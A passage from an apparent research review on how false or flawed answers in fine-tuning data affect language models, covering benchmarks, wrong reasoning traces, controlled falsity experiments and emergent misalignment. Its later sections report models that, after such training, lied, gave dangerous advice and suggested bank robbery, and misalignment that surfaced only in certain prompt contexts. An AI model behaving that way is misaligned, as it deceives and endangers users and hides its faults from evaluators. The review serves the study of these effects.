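Hong and colleagues concluded that tuning makes models more faithful but often leaves factuality unchanged or lowers it, and they suggested a trade-off between the two. The table supports this only weakly. Faithfulness fell for two of the seven models, and Vicuna's factuality rose far more than any model's faithfulness did. Some of the models had also gone through preference training, so the changes are not all due to instruction tuning.

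A larger comparison further supports the pattern. In *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?*, Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2024) ran the leaderboard's tests on more models, including 13 base and tuned pairs of standard transformers. After tuning, faithfulness rose in 12 of the 13 pairs, while factuality rose in about half and fell in the others. Models with recurrent layers, which compress earlier text into a fixed-size state, did not become more faithful.

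The faithfulness score includes tests of following instructions, which improved in all 13 pairs, often by more than ten points. Reading comprehension, which better reflects faithfulness to a document, fell in nine of them. The leaderboard's summarisation tests measure word overlap with a reference summary, so they do not directly check for invented details. Another of its tests, HaluEval, measures whether the model can recognise hallucinated answers, but Namjoo and colleagues found that these answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so length alone is nearly enough to tell them apart.

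The factuality score also combines different kinds of tests. Three of its six tests require the model to recall an answer. The other three are multiple-choice TruthfulQA and two tests of judging whether statements are true, and Hong and colleagues observed that models were better at judging than at producing accurate text. In a result that bears directly on FANNO, Huang and colleagues report that tuning raised the TruthfulQA score of every model they tested but did not help any of them on TriviaQA, a closed-book test of trivia. A gain on TruthfulQA is therefore weak evidence that a tuned model will recall facts more accurately.

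Newer tests of document grounding check directly for invented content. In the current version of Harvey LAB-AA, a set of 120 legal tasks, Artificial Analysis checks each piece of work against the source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. This standard is much closer to what a user needs than word overlap is, but the published standings compare finished products from different developers, so they cannot isolate the effect of the answers used in training.

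### Preference ratings

In preference tests, a person or a model judges which answer is better. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores conversations from 1 to 10. One of its 80 opening requests is for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, for which an engaging style counts at least as much as accuracy. After training on FANNO data, LLaMA-2-7B's MT-Bench score rose from 3.97 to 5.11, while its MMLU score rose by only about one point. Human votes remain a common way to rank models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows four companies within 25 points of each other on the Arena leaderboard in March 2026. A 25-point lead corresponds to winning only about 53% or 54% of votes.

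*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed how far human ratings can diverge from factual accuracy. The researchers trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. On more targeted tests, however, the models closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge, and the raters often missed the difference.

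The experiment did not vary whether the training answers were true, so it cannot show that false answers did damage. It does show that a preference score is weak evidence that such answers were harmless.

### A more decisive test

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to train student models on corrected and uncorrected versions of the same answers, then have each student write its own answers to the test questions. On closed-book questions, they should count correct, wrong and declined answers separately. Suppose two students each answer 30 out of 100 questions correctly, but one gives 60 wrong answers and declines 10 questions, while the other gives 20 wrong answers and declines 50. Their accuracy is equal, although the first gives three times as many wrong answers. A single combined score can also mislead. A model that declined every question would have scored zero on the first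 AA-Omniscience index and placed fourth out of 36 models.

Grading written answers used to be the main obstacle, but it is now much easier when a reference answer exists. Chandak and colleagues measured how well different graders agreed with a reliable rule-based check on a set of mathematics problems, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A grader with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 when it had the reference answer. A far larger model scored 0.72 without it, and multiple-choice scoring got 0.26, mostly because it gave credit for problems the model could not solve without seeing the answer choices. Long answers would still need to be checked claim by claim, with the numbers of true and false claims reported separately.

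The students should also answer some of the questions with a document provided, including documents that contradict common knowledge and documents that don't contain the answer. Training on answers that are faithful to a document might make a student better at using sources without improving its answers from memory, and might even make those answers worse.

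## The view that the form of an answer matters more than its truth

The suggestion in *FANNO* that partly false answers can still improve a model is part of an older argument. According to this argument, a model gets nearly all of its knowledge and abilities from pretraining. Instruction tuning then teaches it how to answer, including how to set out an explanation, how much detail to give and when to stop. A training answer can demonstrate all of this even if its facts are wrong, so developers should worry more about the form of the answers than about their truth. The strongest evidence comes from mathematics, where student models trained only on solutions with wrong results have done almost as well as those trained on correct ones.

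### The premises

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave an early statement of this view's premises in *LIMA*, calling it the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining, and later training teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If so, a few good examples should be enough for that later training. Zhou and colleagues trained a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 selected examples. Human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons, and tended to prefer them to those of the same base model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

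LIMA did not test false answers. Its examples came from well-rated forum posts, wikiHow articles and the researchers' own writing. In a side experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, with and without their usual filters. The model trained on filtered answers scored half a point higher on a scale from 1 to 6. Because the filters selected for votes, length and style, the experiment shows that some kind of quality matters, but not whether truth does.

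Other work supports the idea that tuning brings out a way of answering that the model already has. Hewitt (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, found that models learned to follow instructions when trained on responses without the instructions. Even models tuned on a narrow kind of text, such as poetry, could write a recipe on request, a skill they are unlikely to have learned from the poems.

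In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023), worked examples with mismatched inputs and outputs were almost as useful as correct ones when there were up to 50 training records per task, and slightly less useful at 200. This is only indirect evidence that form matters more than truth, because the examples were part of the prompt and the model never had to reproduce the mismatched outputs.

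Critics have questioned how far the hypothesis extends. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that LIMA and its successors mainly tested chat, where a model needs little more than a new style. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) estimates that superficial changes account for much of what alignment adds, especially in safety and in reducing toxic language, but not all of it. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the debate has suffered partly because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely, so supporters offered unrelated arguments and critics could choose their own interpretation.

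Even if the hypothesis is right, the conclusion about false answers follows only if a student model can learn the form of an answer without learning its errors. The training loss rewards imitating both, so only experiments can show what the student learns from a flawed answer.

### Wrong results and scrambled steps

Reasoning traces, the written steps between a problem and its final answer, suit such experiments because a program can check the final answer and researchers can damage the steps in controlled ways. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, started with 4,618 traces in which the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview had solved a mathematics problem correctly. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these traces, other copies on damaged versions, and another on the same number of traces that ended in a wrong answer. The scores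 below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training traces | Average score | Difference from correct traces |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 54.2 | −12.1 |
| Correct | 66.3 | |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 | −3.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 | −4.3 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 | −63.6 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 | −9.1 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | −10.2 |
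| All steps deleted, written-up solution kept | 49.5 | −16.8 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 | −21.8 |

(The paper prints 56.7 as the average before training, but the four scores it lists average 54.2.)

Student models trained on wrong answers gained almost three quarters as much as those trained on correct traces. Most of the 3.2-point gap comes from AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems, where the student trained on wrong answers solved three fewer. Each condition had only one training run, so the true gap could easily be a few points larger or smaller.

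Changing the order of the steps did much more damage. The student trained on shuffled traces copied the phrases of careful reasoning, but over 92% of its responses began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Deleting the steps left a correct, fully explained solution in every record, yet the student trained on these records performed worse than it had before training.

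Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and the content of individual steps has little effect. The row with all digits replaced does not fit that conclusion, and the loss function suggests why. Suppose each digit has a 70% chance of being replaced by a random digit from 0 to 9. The original digit then appears 37% of the time (30% untouched, plus 7% where the random digit matches), while each of the other nine appears 7% of the time. A student that can work out the original digit still minimizes its loss by giving that digit the highest probability. When every digit is random, each of the ten appears 10% of the time, and the student can do no better than write digits at random. The partial corruption may therefore have done little harm because the errors were scattered and the correct digit was still the most common. Errors that recurred in the same form would not cancel out in this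 way.

### Wrong traces against correct ones

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, found that wrong traces written by a model can be more useful than correct solutions written by people. Their main teacher model, Gemma-2-27B-IT, made 64 attempts at each training problem, and they sorted the attempts by whether the final answer was right. They trained smaller student models on the wrong attempts, the correct attempts or the human solutions, and reported the best test score each student reached during training.

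On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Gemma-2-2B scored 40% after training on wrong traces, 38% after correct ones and 29% after human solutions. On the harder problems of MATH, it scored 19%, 23% and 17% respectively. Wrong traces beat human solutions on MATH by about ten problems out of 500, but not for every model. Llama-3.1-8B's best score was higher with wrong traces than with human solutions (23% against 19%), but its average over all runs was lower (15% against 17%). Qwen2.5-1.5B, which could already solve 53% of the problems, did better with human solutions.

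The human solutions were also a weak baseline. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B scored no higher on MATH after training on these solutions than they had beforehand with four worked examples in the prompt.

Chandra and colleagues attribute the result to how closely the training text resembles what the student model would generate. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B's loss was 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.58 on the wrong traces, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.42 and 0.56. To test the idea, they had the teacher model reword the human solutions without changing the mathematics. Gemma-2-2B's best MATH score rose from 17% to 20%, and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%, higher than with either kind of model-written trace.

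Rewording clearly helped, but closeness may not be the whole reason, since rewording lowered the text's perplexity (a measure of how unexpected the text is to the model) by only about 3%. In the paper's printed example, the reworded solution ends with the "Final Answer" line that the prompt specifies, while the human solution does not. Some of the gain could come from learning this format, which would still be a gain from form.

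Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They used Qwen3-4B to generate 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems, which gave 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 wrong ones, and trained four base or instruction-tuned models on each set. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the models trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct solutions, and 94.7% of their improvement. The results were similar on tests of science, general knowledge and programming, and when a model from another family generated the solutions.

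Results varied between models. With the standard loss, Qwen3-4B-Base scored slightly higher with wrong traces (43.2) than with correct ones (42.8), while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 17.5 to 29.2 with correct traces but only to 26.7 with wrong ones. The set of wrong traces was also 16% larger, and it probably contained more attempts at hard problems, since a teacher gets those wrong most often. Both differences could have offset some of the damage from errors.

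### Why a wrong trace can still teach

A wrong final answer often results from one mistake in an otherwise sound solution. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the problem is to multiply the fractions 8/4, 12/8, 16/12 and so on up to 2008/2004. Two traces both simplify the fractions and cancel nearly everything, but one starts counting at 1 and gets the correct answer, 502, while the other starts at 2 and gets 503/2. A student would do well to imitate almost every token in the wrong trace.

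A correct final answer can come from bad reasoning. One of Chandra and colleagues' problems asks how many ways there are to choose four courses from six if the choice must include English and at least one of the two mathematics courses. The answer is 9. In one trace, the teacher counted the same three combinations three times and got 9 by luck. In another, it correctly split the problem into three cases but miscounted two of them and got 15. A filter on final answers would keep the first solution and discard the better one. The researchers also read ten of Gemma's traces with correct answers and ten with wrong answers. They judged the reasoning wrong in four of the first group and found only minor problems in six of the second. Twenty traces are too few for a reliable rate, but the traces the student trains on clearly differ less than the labels "correct" and "wrong" imply.

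If this is the explanation, traces without sound steps should not help. Chandra and colleagues tested this by asking the teacher for thoroughly flawed solutions. In one problem, 32 gallons of lemonade take 24 lemons, and the task is to find how many lemons 4 gallons take. The flawed solution multiplies the ratio by the square root of 24, later divides by a cube root, and gets 9.26 instead of 3. The researchers mixed such traces with correct ones and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture.

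| Training data | Best MATH score | Loss at the start of training |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 17% | 0.86 |
| Correct traces | 23% | 0.57 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 19% | 0.58 |
| 25% thoroughly flawed | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% thoroughly flawed | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% thoroughly flawed | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% thoroughly flawed | 8% | 0.59 |

All the model-written sets were about equally close to the student's own way of writing, but scores fell from 23% to 8% as the share of bad reasoning rose. The lowest score was below the 12% that the untrained model scored without examples. Closeness can explain why model-written text is easier to learn from than human text, but not why scores differed among the model-written sets. The ordinary wrong traces had about the same effect as a set in which a quarter of the solutions were nonsense.

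Yu and colleagues also checked whether students had memorised the errors, by testing them on the same problems they had trained on. Qwen3-4B-Base solved about 13% of these problems before training. After training only on wrong solutions to them, it solved 34.6%, close to the 36.4% it reached with correct solutions. A student that had memorised the wrong answers would have scored worse than before. But the design made memorising difficult. The wrong set had more than eight traces per problem on average, and failed attempts at one problem often end in different answers, so there may have been no single wrong answer to learn. A dataset of invented facts, by contrast, usually has one answer to each question.

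In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues trained larger students only on problems they could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. Qwen3-8B-Base had 444 such problems and Qwen3-14B-Base had 643. Both students improved about as much as they did with 3,000 randomly chosen problems. This fits the premise that tuning teaches a model to use what it already has, since the problems contained little for the students to learn.

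### Correct answers in a harmful form

If form matters more than truth, training on correct traces in a bad form should harm a model. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, showed that it can. When a teacher model cannot solve a problem, developers sometimes show it the correct answer and ask for a trace that leads there. To test this practice, the researchers had Qwen3-8B write solutions to 935 problems, once without the answers and once with them, kept only the correct traces, and trained the same model on each set.

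The student model trained on traces written without the answer scored 95.1% on the MATH-500 benchmark, about the same as before training. The student trained on traces written towards a known answer scored 78.9%, and on the harder AIME problems it scored 27.2 points lower than the other student. Traces written towards an answer were more likely to state it near the start and then justify it, and the student trained on them did the same on problems whose answers it had not seen. Shortening the traces written without the answer to the same length did no harm, which rules out length as the cause.

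The instruction caused most of the drop in MATH-500 scores, which shrank from 16.2 points to 4.3 when the teacher could see the answer but had to derive it before stating it. Lee and colleagues found no drop on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, another case in which such tests do not detect a change in what the model writes.

The 16.2-point drop here is about five times the 3.2-point drop that Li and colleagues found with wrong answers. The ratio means little in itself because the student models, traces and benchmarks differ. But a filter that checks only the final answer would keep all the traces that caused the larger drop and reject all those that caused the smaller one.

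### Tasks and comparisons that limit the claim

Correctness matters more when a task does not allow nearly correct solutions. In Countdown, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For the target 57 and the numbers 50, 42, 63 and 86, a correct trace ends with (86 − 50) + 63 − 42. A wrong trace contains the step 63 − 6 = 57, never produces the 6, and ends with an expression that equals 31. The solution to a Countdown problem is the sequence of operations, so a failed trace contains no working solution for the student model to learn from.

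Chandra and colleagues trained three student models on 7,131 correct Countdown traces and, separately, on 7,131 wrong ones. Gemma-2-2B reached 36% accuracy with correct traces and 16% with wrong ones, Llama-3.1-8B reached 38% and 21%, and Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 34% and 18%. Training on wrong traces still helped, since before training none of the models could solve any of the problems without examples. But it was only about half as effective as training on correct traces, even though the same teacher model wrote both sets.

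The argument also depends on pretraining. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems. Some models saw correct final answers preceded by traces from unrelated problems. On problems as long as those in training, these models got 82% right, compared with 88% for models trained without traces. On longer problems, which needed 20 operations, models trained on valid traces scored 83%, those trained on unrelated traces 17% and those trained without traces 18%. Always answering zero would score about 15%. The unrelated traces had the right form but did not help at either length. A pretrained model can fill in steps that its training data gets wrong, but these models had nowhere else to learn them.

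The comparison in *Hint Tuning* cannot show that wrong traces are better than correct ones, though it is sometimes read that way. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted to make reasoning models write less. They trained one student on 1,000 unfiltered traces and another on only the 421 that had reached a correct answer. The first student scored higher on two competition tests, by 50.0% to 43.3% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% to 33.3% on HMMT 2025.

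That student had more than twice as much data, so its advantage could come from quantity alone. As Fan and colleagues point out, the filter also removed many of the long traces on hard problems, so the two sets differed in length and difficulty. Each test has 30 problems, so the gaps are two and six problems. Both students scored well below the untrained model's 73.3% on AIME 2025. A fair comparison would match the 421 correct traces with 421 wrong ones of similar length on the same problems.

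Data quantity also complicates one of Yu and colleagues' results. Adding five wrong traces for each of 512 correct ones raised a student model's average score from 20.4% to 26.4%, but it also made the training set six times as large. The result is useful to a developer who has run out of correct traces, though the benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew.

### From reasoning to facts

Medical questions fall between mathematics and plain recall, because explaining an answer takes both reasoning and facts that the student model cannot work out. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a stronger teacher model's explanations of medical exam questions. All the explanations ended in the correct option, and the teacher wrote nearly all of them without seeing the answer. The student's accuracy, by majority vote over 64 attempts, rose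 from 74.7% to 84.1%, but its explanations contained more factual errors. A judge model flagged errors in 30.6% of the student's steps before training and 50.3% afterwards, compared with 17.3% of the teacher's. Two clinical experts labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them, and each found that the error rate rose by about 13 percentage points.

Even when the student chose the correct option both before and after training, the share of faulty steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. The teacher had seen the answer for 4.3% of the training traces, which is the fault that Lee and colleagues describe. Leaving out these traces reduced the average increase from 16.0 to 11.8 points on a subset of the questions.

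Jiang and colleagues suggest that a capable student model can imitate an expert's way of explaining without having the knowledge to support each claim. This agrees with the view that tuning mainly teaches form, but makes that view much less reassuring, because learning to write like a specialist made the student produce more false statements, even though its training explanations were more accurate than its own had been. But Mistral-7B, which started with much lower accuracy and more errors, made fewer errors after the same kind of training.

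A fact recalled from memory is a harder case still, because it has no intermediate steps. If a training answer wrongly says the Port Ellery lighthouse opened in 1891, it contains no sound method for the student to learn, whereas the fractions example showed how to cancel correctly despite its wrong starting point. The student can learn that a question about a year calls for a short, direct reply with a year in it. That may be useful for a lighthouse it knows about, but it can't calculate the date for one it has never come across, so a reply in that form will be a guess.

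A student model can learn more from longer factual answers. A biography with a wrong birth date can still show which events to include and how to order them, so the results on reasoning traces may carry over to the quality of the writing. Those results do not show that the dates in the student's own biographies will be right. The experiments scored mathematics, code and multiple-choice answers, and a student that has learned to check its arithmetic can correct a slip before giving its final answer. Checking an imperfectly learned date in the same way requires another fact that the student has already learned.

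## The view that false answers teach a model to answer falsely

Much of the evidence that wrong answers do little harm comes from mathematics, where a wrong solution can still contain many correct steps. Researchers who trained models on false answers to other kinds of questions found that the damage grew with the share of false answers. In some experiments, the models also began to give harmful advice on subjects that were not in the training data. But the false answers in these experiments were deliberate, and usually much more common than in ordinary data, where audits find that about one answer in ten is false. How well the results apply to real training data therefore depends on which kinds of error did the damage.

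### Cho's controlled experiment

Cho (2024), in *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, built a dataset called FACO (Falsity-Controllable) to set the share of false answers exactly. It has about 20,000 questions, most of them multiple-choice, from nine existing datasets on school science, common sense, reasoning and programming. For each question, ChatGPT wrote one explanation of the right answer and another of a randomly chosen wrong option. Cho instructed it not to mention the right answer in the second explanation, and had it try again if it did. The programming tasks had no options, so Cho used answers to other tasks as their false answers.

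Cho trained the 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 1 and LLaMA 2 on this data with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the answers false. Each training set kept the false answers from the previous one and added more, which limited the differences between the sets. Cho then tested the models on 16 benchmarks, with 5 to 25 solved examples in each prompt.

| False answers in training | LLaMA 1, average | LLaMA 1, MMLU | LLaMA 2, average | LLaMA 2, MMLU |
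|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 53.6 | 45.7 | 56.2 | 55.1 |
| 0% | 54.7 | 53.0 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| 25% | 52.8 | 50.0 | 55.8 | 54.4 |
| 50% | 52.1 | 48.1 | 54.1 | 52.7 |
| 75% | 50.1 | 39.4 | 51.1 | 49.3 |
| 100% | 48.0 | 26.5 | 45.7 | 19.7 |

LLaMA 2 started with higher scores than LLaMA 1 but ended with a lower average. Its MMLU score fell by 8 points as the share of false answers rose from 0 to 75%, then by almost 30 more as the share rose to 100%.

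The wrong options were chosen at random, which may explain the sudden drop. If every question has four options and half the training answers are false, the right option is the answer 50% of the time and each wrong option about 17%. The student therefore still does best by favouring the right option, as with the partly corrupted digits in reasoning traces. When 75% of the answers are false, all four options are equally common. At 100%, the right option never appears, so the student does best by working out which option is right and choosing another.

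### Why a score below chance requires knowledge

A model with no information about MMLU's four-option questions would get about 25% of them right. The benchmark has roughly 14,000 questions, so the standard error of a guesser's score is about 0.4 points, which is too small for bad luck to explain LLaMA 2's 19.7%. A model can do reliably worse than guessing only if it has some information about which options are right.

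A simple calculation gives an idea of how much. Suppose the model recognises the right option on a share k of the questions, always avoids it there, and guesses on the rest. Its expected score, in per cent, is

$$25(1-k)$$

A score of 19.7 implies that k is about 21%. For a model that uses its knowledge to answer correctly, the expected score is 25 + 75k, so the untuned LLaMA 2's score of 55.1 implies that it had learned about 40% of the answers. On these assumptions, tuning on the fully false data made the model avoid about half of the right answers it had learned. LLaMA 1 had learned fewer of the answers, and its score ended close to chance.

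LLaMA 2 also answered falsely on subjects that the training data did not cover. When asked whom to visit when sick, it chose an engineer over a doctor and wrote a paragraph praising engineers. It answered that humans live on the Sun because the Sun is large and provides heat and light. Cho describes this as learning to lie. The scores show that the model's knowledge influenced its wrong choices, but not that it intended to deceive, since the training rewarded avoiding the right option.

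LLaMA 2 scored only slightly lower on several benchmarks when trained on fully false data instead of clean data. It lost 0.5 points on LAMBADA (a test of predicting a passage's last word), 0.6 on HellaSwag, 2.0 on OpenbookQA, 2.3 on SQuAD and 2.6 on PIQA (a test of everyday physical reasoning). The small drop on OpenbookQA is surprising because FACO includes questions from that dataset. By contrast, LLaMA 2 lost 53 points on a test of combining concepts and 19 on a test of logical deduction.

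The format of the tests may explain some of this. MMLU lists its options, as most of FACO's questions probably did, whereas HellaSwag and similar tests usually compare the probabilities of different pieces of text. A student could learn to avoid the right item in a list without much change in how it continues a passage. Cho did not test this explanation.

When Cho retrained the fully corrupted LLaMA 2 on clean data, the model regained much of its lost performance on most benchmarks but did not match a model trained only on clean data. In the abstract of the published version, Cho describes restoring the original performance as "verging on irreversible", but the retraining results in the earlier version support a milder conclusion.

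### Ouyang and colleagues on thresholds

Real datasets rarely contain only false answers, so developers need to know how many a model can tolerate. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers about coding, finance, health or law, with between 10 and 90% of the answers in each set wrong. The finance, health and law data came in two versions, one with obvious errors and one with subtle ones, while the coding data had only obvious errors. An obvious error might be advice to put all one's money into high-risk stocks, and a subtle one might be a confident account of patent law based on a rule the United States has since replaced.

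Ouyang and colleagues contradict themselves about their results. They write in the abstract that 10–25% incorrect data dramatically lowers performance in the domain, and in the conclusion that it dramatically lowers safety. But in the results section they call the effects of these amounts insignificant. To help resolve this, the table below gives the percentage of answers that a judge model rated poor or dangerous, calculated from the counts in their appendix.

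| Wrong answers in training | Coding, obvious | Finance, obvious | Finance, subtle | Health, obvious | Health, subtle | Law, obvious | Law, subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49 | 85 | 67 | 77 | 84 | 90 | 85 |
| 75% | 29 | 58 | 6 | 56 | 22 | 41 | 10 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Of the untuned GPT-4o's answers, 4% were poor or dangerous in coding and none were in the other three subjects. By this measure, tuning on data with 10 or 25% wrong answers did almost no damage, and most of the harm appeared when wrong answers outnumbered correct ones. The estimates are rough because each percentage is based on about 100 answers, or about 50 for the subtle errors in finance and health. The judge may also have missed some subtle errors.

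The share of answers rated excellent, however, fell from 89% for the untuned model to 16% for the finance model trained on 10% obvious errors, from 92% to 42% in health, and from 78% to 9% in law. This may be the dramatic decline that Ouyang and colleagues described. But if the errors had caused it, more errors should have made it worse, and the finance model trained on 50% obvious errors had 17% excellent answers, about the same as the one trained on 10%.

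Tuning itself is a more likely cause, perhaps because the training answers were shorter or plainer than GPT-4o's own. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the point marked "100% correct" in the paper's graphs is GPT-4o without tuning. Training a model on 6,000 correct answers would have separated the effect of tuning from the effect of incorrect answers.

Ouyang and colleagues also asked the models questions unrelated to their training. The finance model trained on 90% obvious errors recommended pouring water on burning oil. With 90% wrong data, the rate of harmful answers in finance was 22.5% for obvious errors and 38.9% for subtle ones. In law, the rates were 29.7% and 46.5%. Both subjects had a rate of zero when 50% or less of the data was wrong, and coding had a rate of zero at every level. The paper gives no separate figures for health, because the table for that subject repeats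 the finance results. Some of the rates seem to come from only a few dozen answers (2.3%, for example, is one in 43 or 44), so a true rate of a few per cent could easily show up as zero.

### Emergent misalignment

Researchers call this spread of harmful behaviour from narrow training to unrelated subjects "emergent misalignment". Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after training GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied when asked factual questions. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that about 20% of its answers were misaligned, and 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

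To measure such behaviour, researchers usually have a judge model rate free-form answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. Under the rule described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 for coherence.

Betley and colleagues used two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in their tests, which suggests that the model learned from the relation between the request and the answer as well as from the code. However, Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained on the classroom version gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the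 test question also mentioned preparing a class.

Insecure code is harmful rather than false, so this experiment alone is weak evidence about hallucinated answers. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested wrong answers directly in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 requests in each of eight subjects, including health, car maintenance, mathematics and science, and answer them correctly, with obvious errors and with subtle errors. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on the wrong answers in any of the subjects, but not after training on the correct ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

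Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and wrong answers while keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but only when 75% of the code was insecure. The 25% figure is lower than Ouyang and colleagues' results for finance and law would suggest. The difference in subjects or Ouyang and colleagues' small number of test answers may explain this.

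Two other papers report large effects in open models. In O'Brien, Young and colleagues' *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a 120-billion-parameter model trained on risky medical, financial and sports advice had an average misalignment rate of 41% on tests outside those subjects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. The training also lowered the model's score on MASK, a test of honesty, from 56.3% to 46.2%.

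### The persona explanation

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to characters that a model learns to imitate in pretraining. They compared GPT-4o before and after training on wrong answers, using a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features. A "toxic persona" feature, which responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, became more active after this training. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the tuned models.

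According to this explanation, the model can lower its loss on thousands of wrong answers at once by becoming more like a character who would give them. That character also behaves badly in other ways, so the model's behaviour changes on subjects outside the training data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open models and traced them to pretraining documents about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on instructions and answers made from the same content did. The instruction-tuning format, which makes the harmful text the assistant's own reply, therefore seems to matter.

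A small amount of good data can reverse much of the change. Wang and colleagues reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code. But standard test questions can miss misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. After training on 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful chat, Dubiński and colleagues' insecure-code model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned when the prompt asked for them in a code template.

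### Wrong answers without harmful content

Bad medical advice is both false and dangerous, so experiments with it cannot show whether falsehood alone is enough. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) used wrong answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports rules. The model wrote a wrong answer to each question and then rewrote it three times, making it worse each time. A judge model rated how wrong the answers were, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels.

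The correct answer to one arithmetic problem is 108. A mildly wrong solution sets up the calculation correctly but gives 110, while a solution from the worst level misreads several quantities and gives 240. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, the wrong answers range from Madrid to "floating in the Gulf of Mexico".

Qwen3.6-27B, the main model in the experiment, gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4% of the time after training on the mildest arithmetic errors and over 60% of the time after training on the worst. In all four subjects, misalignment rose as the untuned model's belief in the training answers fell, with a correlation above 0.8 on Betley and colleagues' questions. After training, the model wrote wrong answers, but in a multiple-choice test it still tended to assign higher probability to the true ones. Its MMLU score changed little, whereas Cho's model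 fell below chance on MMLU, perhaps because most of its training questions were multiple-choice.

The answers the model disbelieved most were also the most absurd, so this experiment cannot fully separate the two explanations. A further experiment kept the false claim fixed. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 recent events whose true outcome the model strongly preferred, and generated two sets of training answers for each false outcome. For one set, they told the model that wrote the answers to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described to it a world in which the outcome was true and had consequences. They removed these instructions before training.

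For 11 of the 12 events, the answers based on a coherent false world caused less misalignment than the other set. Measurements of internal activity suggested that the models trained on them also accepted the false outcome more fully. Among models trained on the other set, misalignment rose with how strongly the model still believed the true outcome (a correlation of 0.96 on Betley and colleagues' questions). Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from training a model to state what it still represents as false. The evidence is only correlational, and the two sets of answers differed in wording as well as in how fully the models accepted them. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset, so screening for harmful content would not have found the problem.

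### Kinds of error

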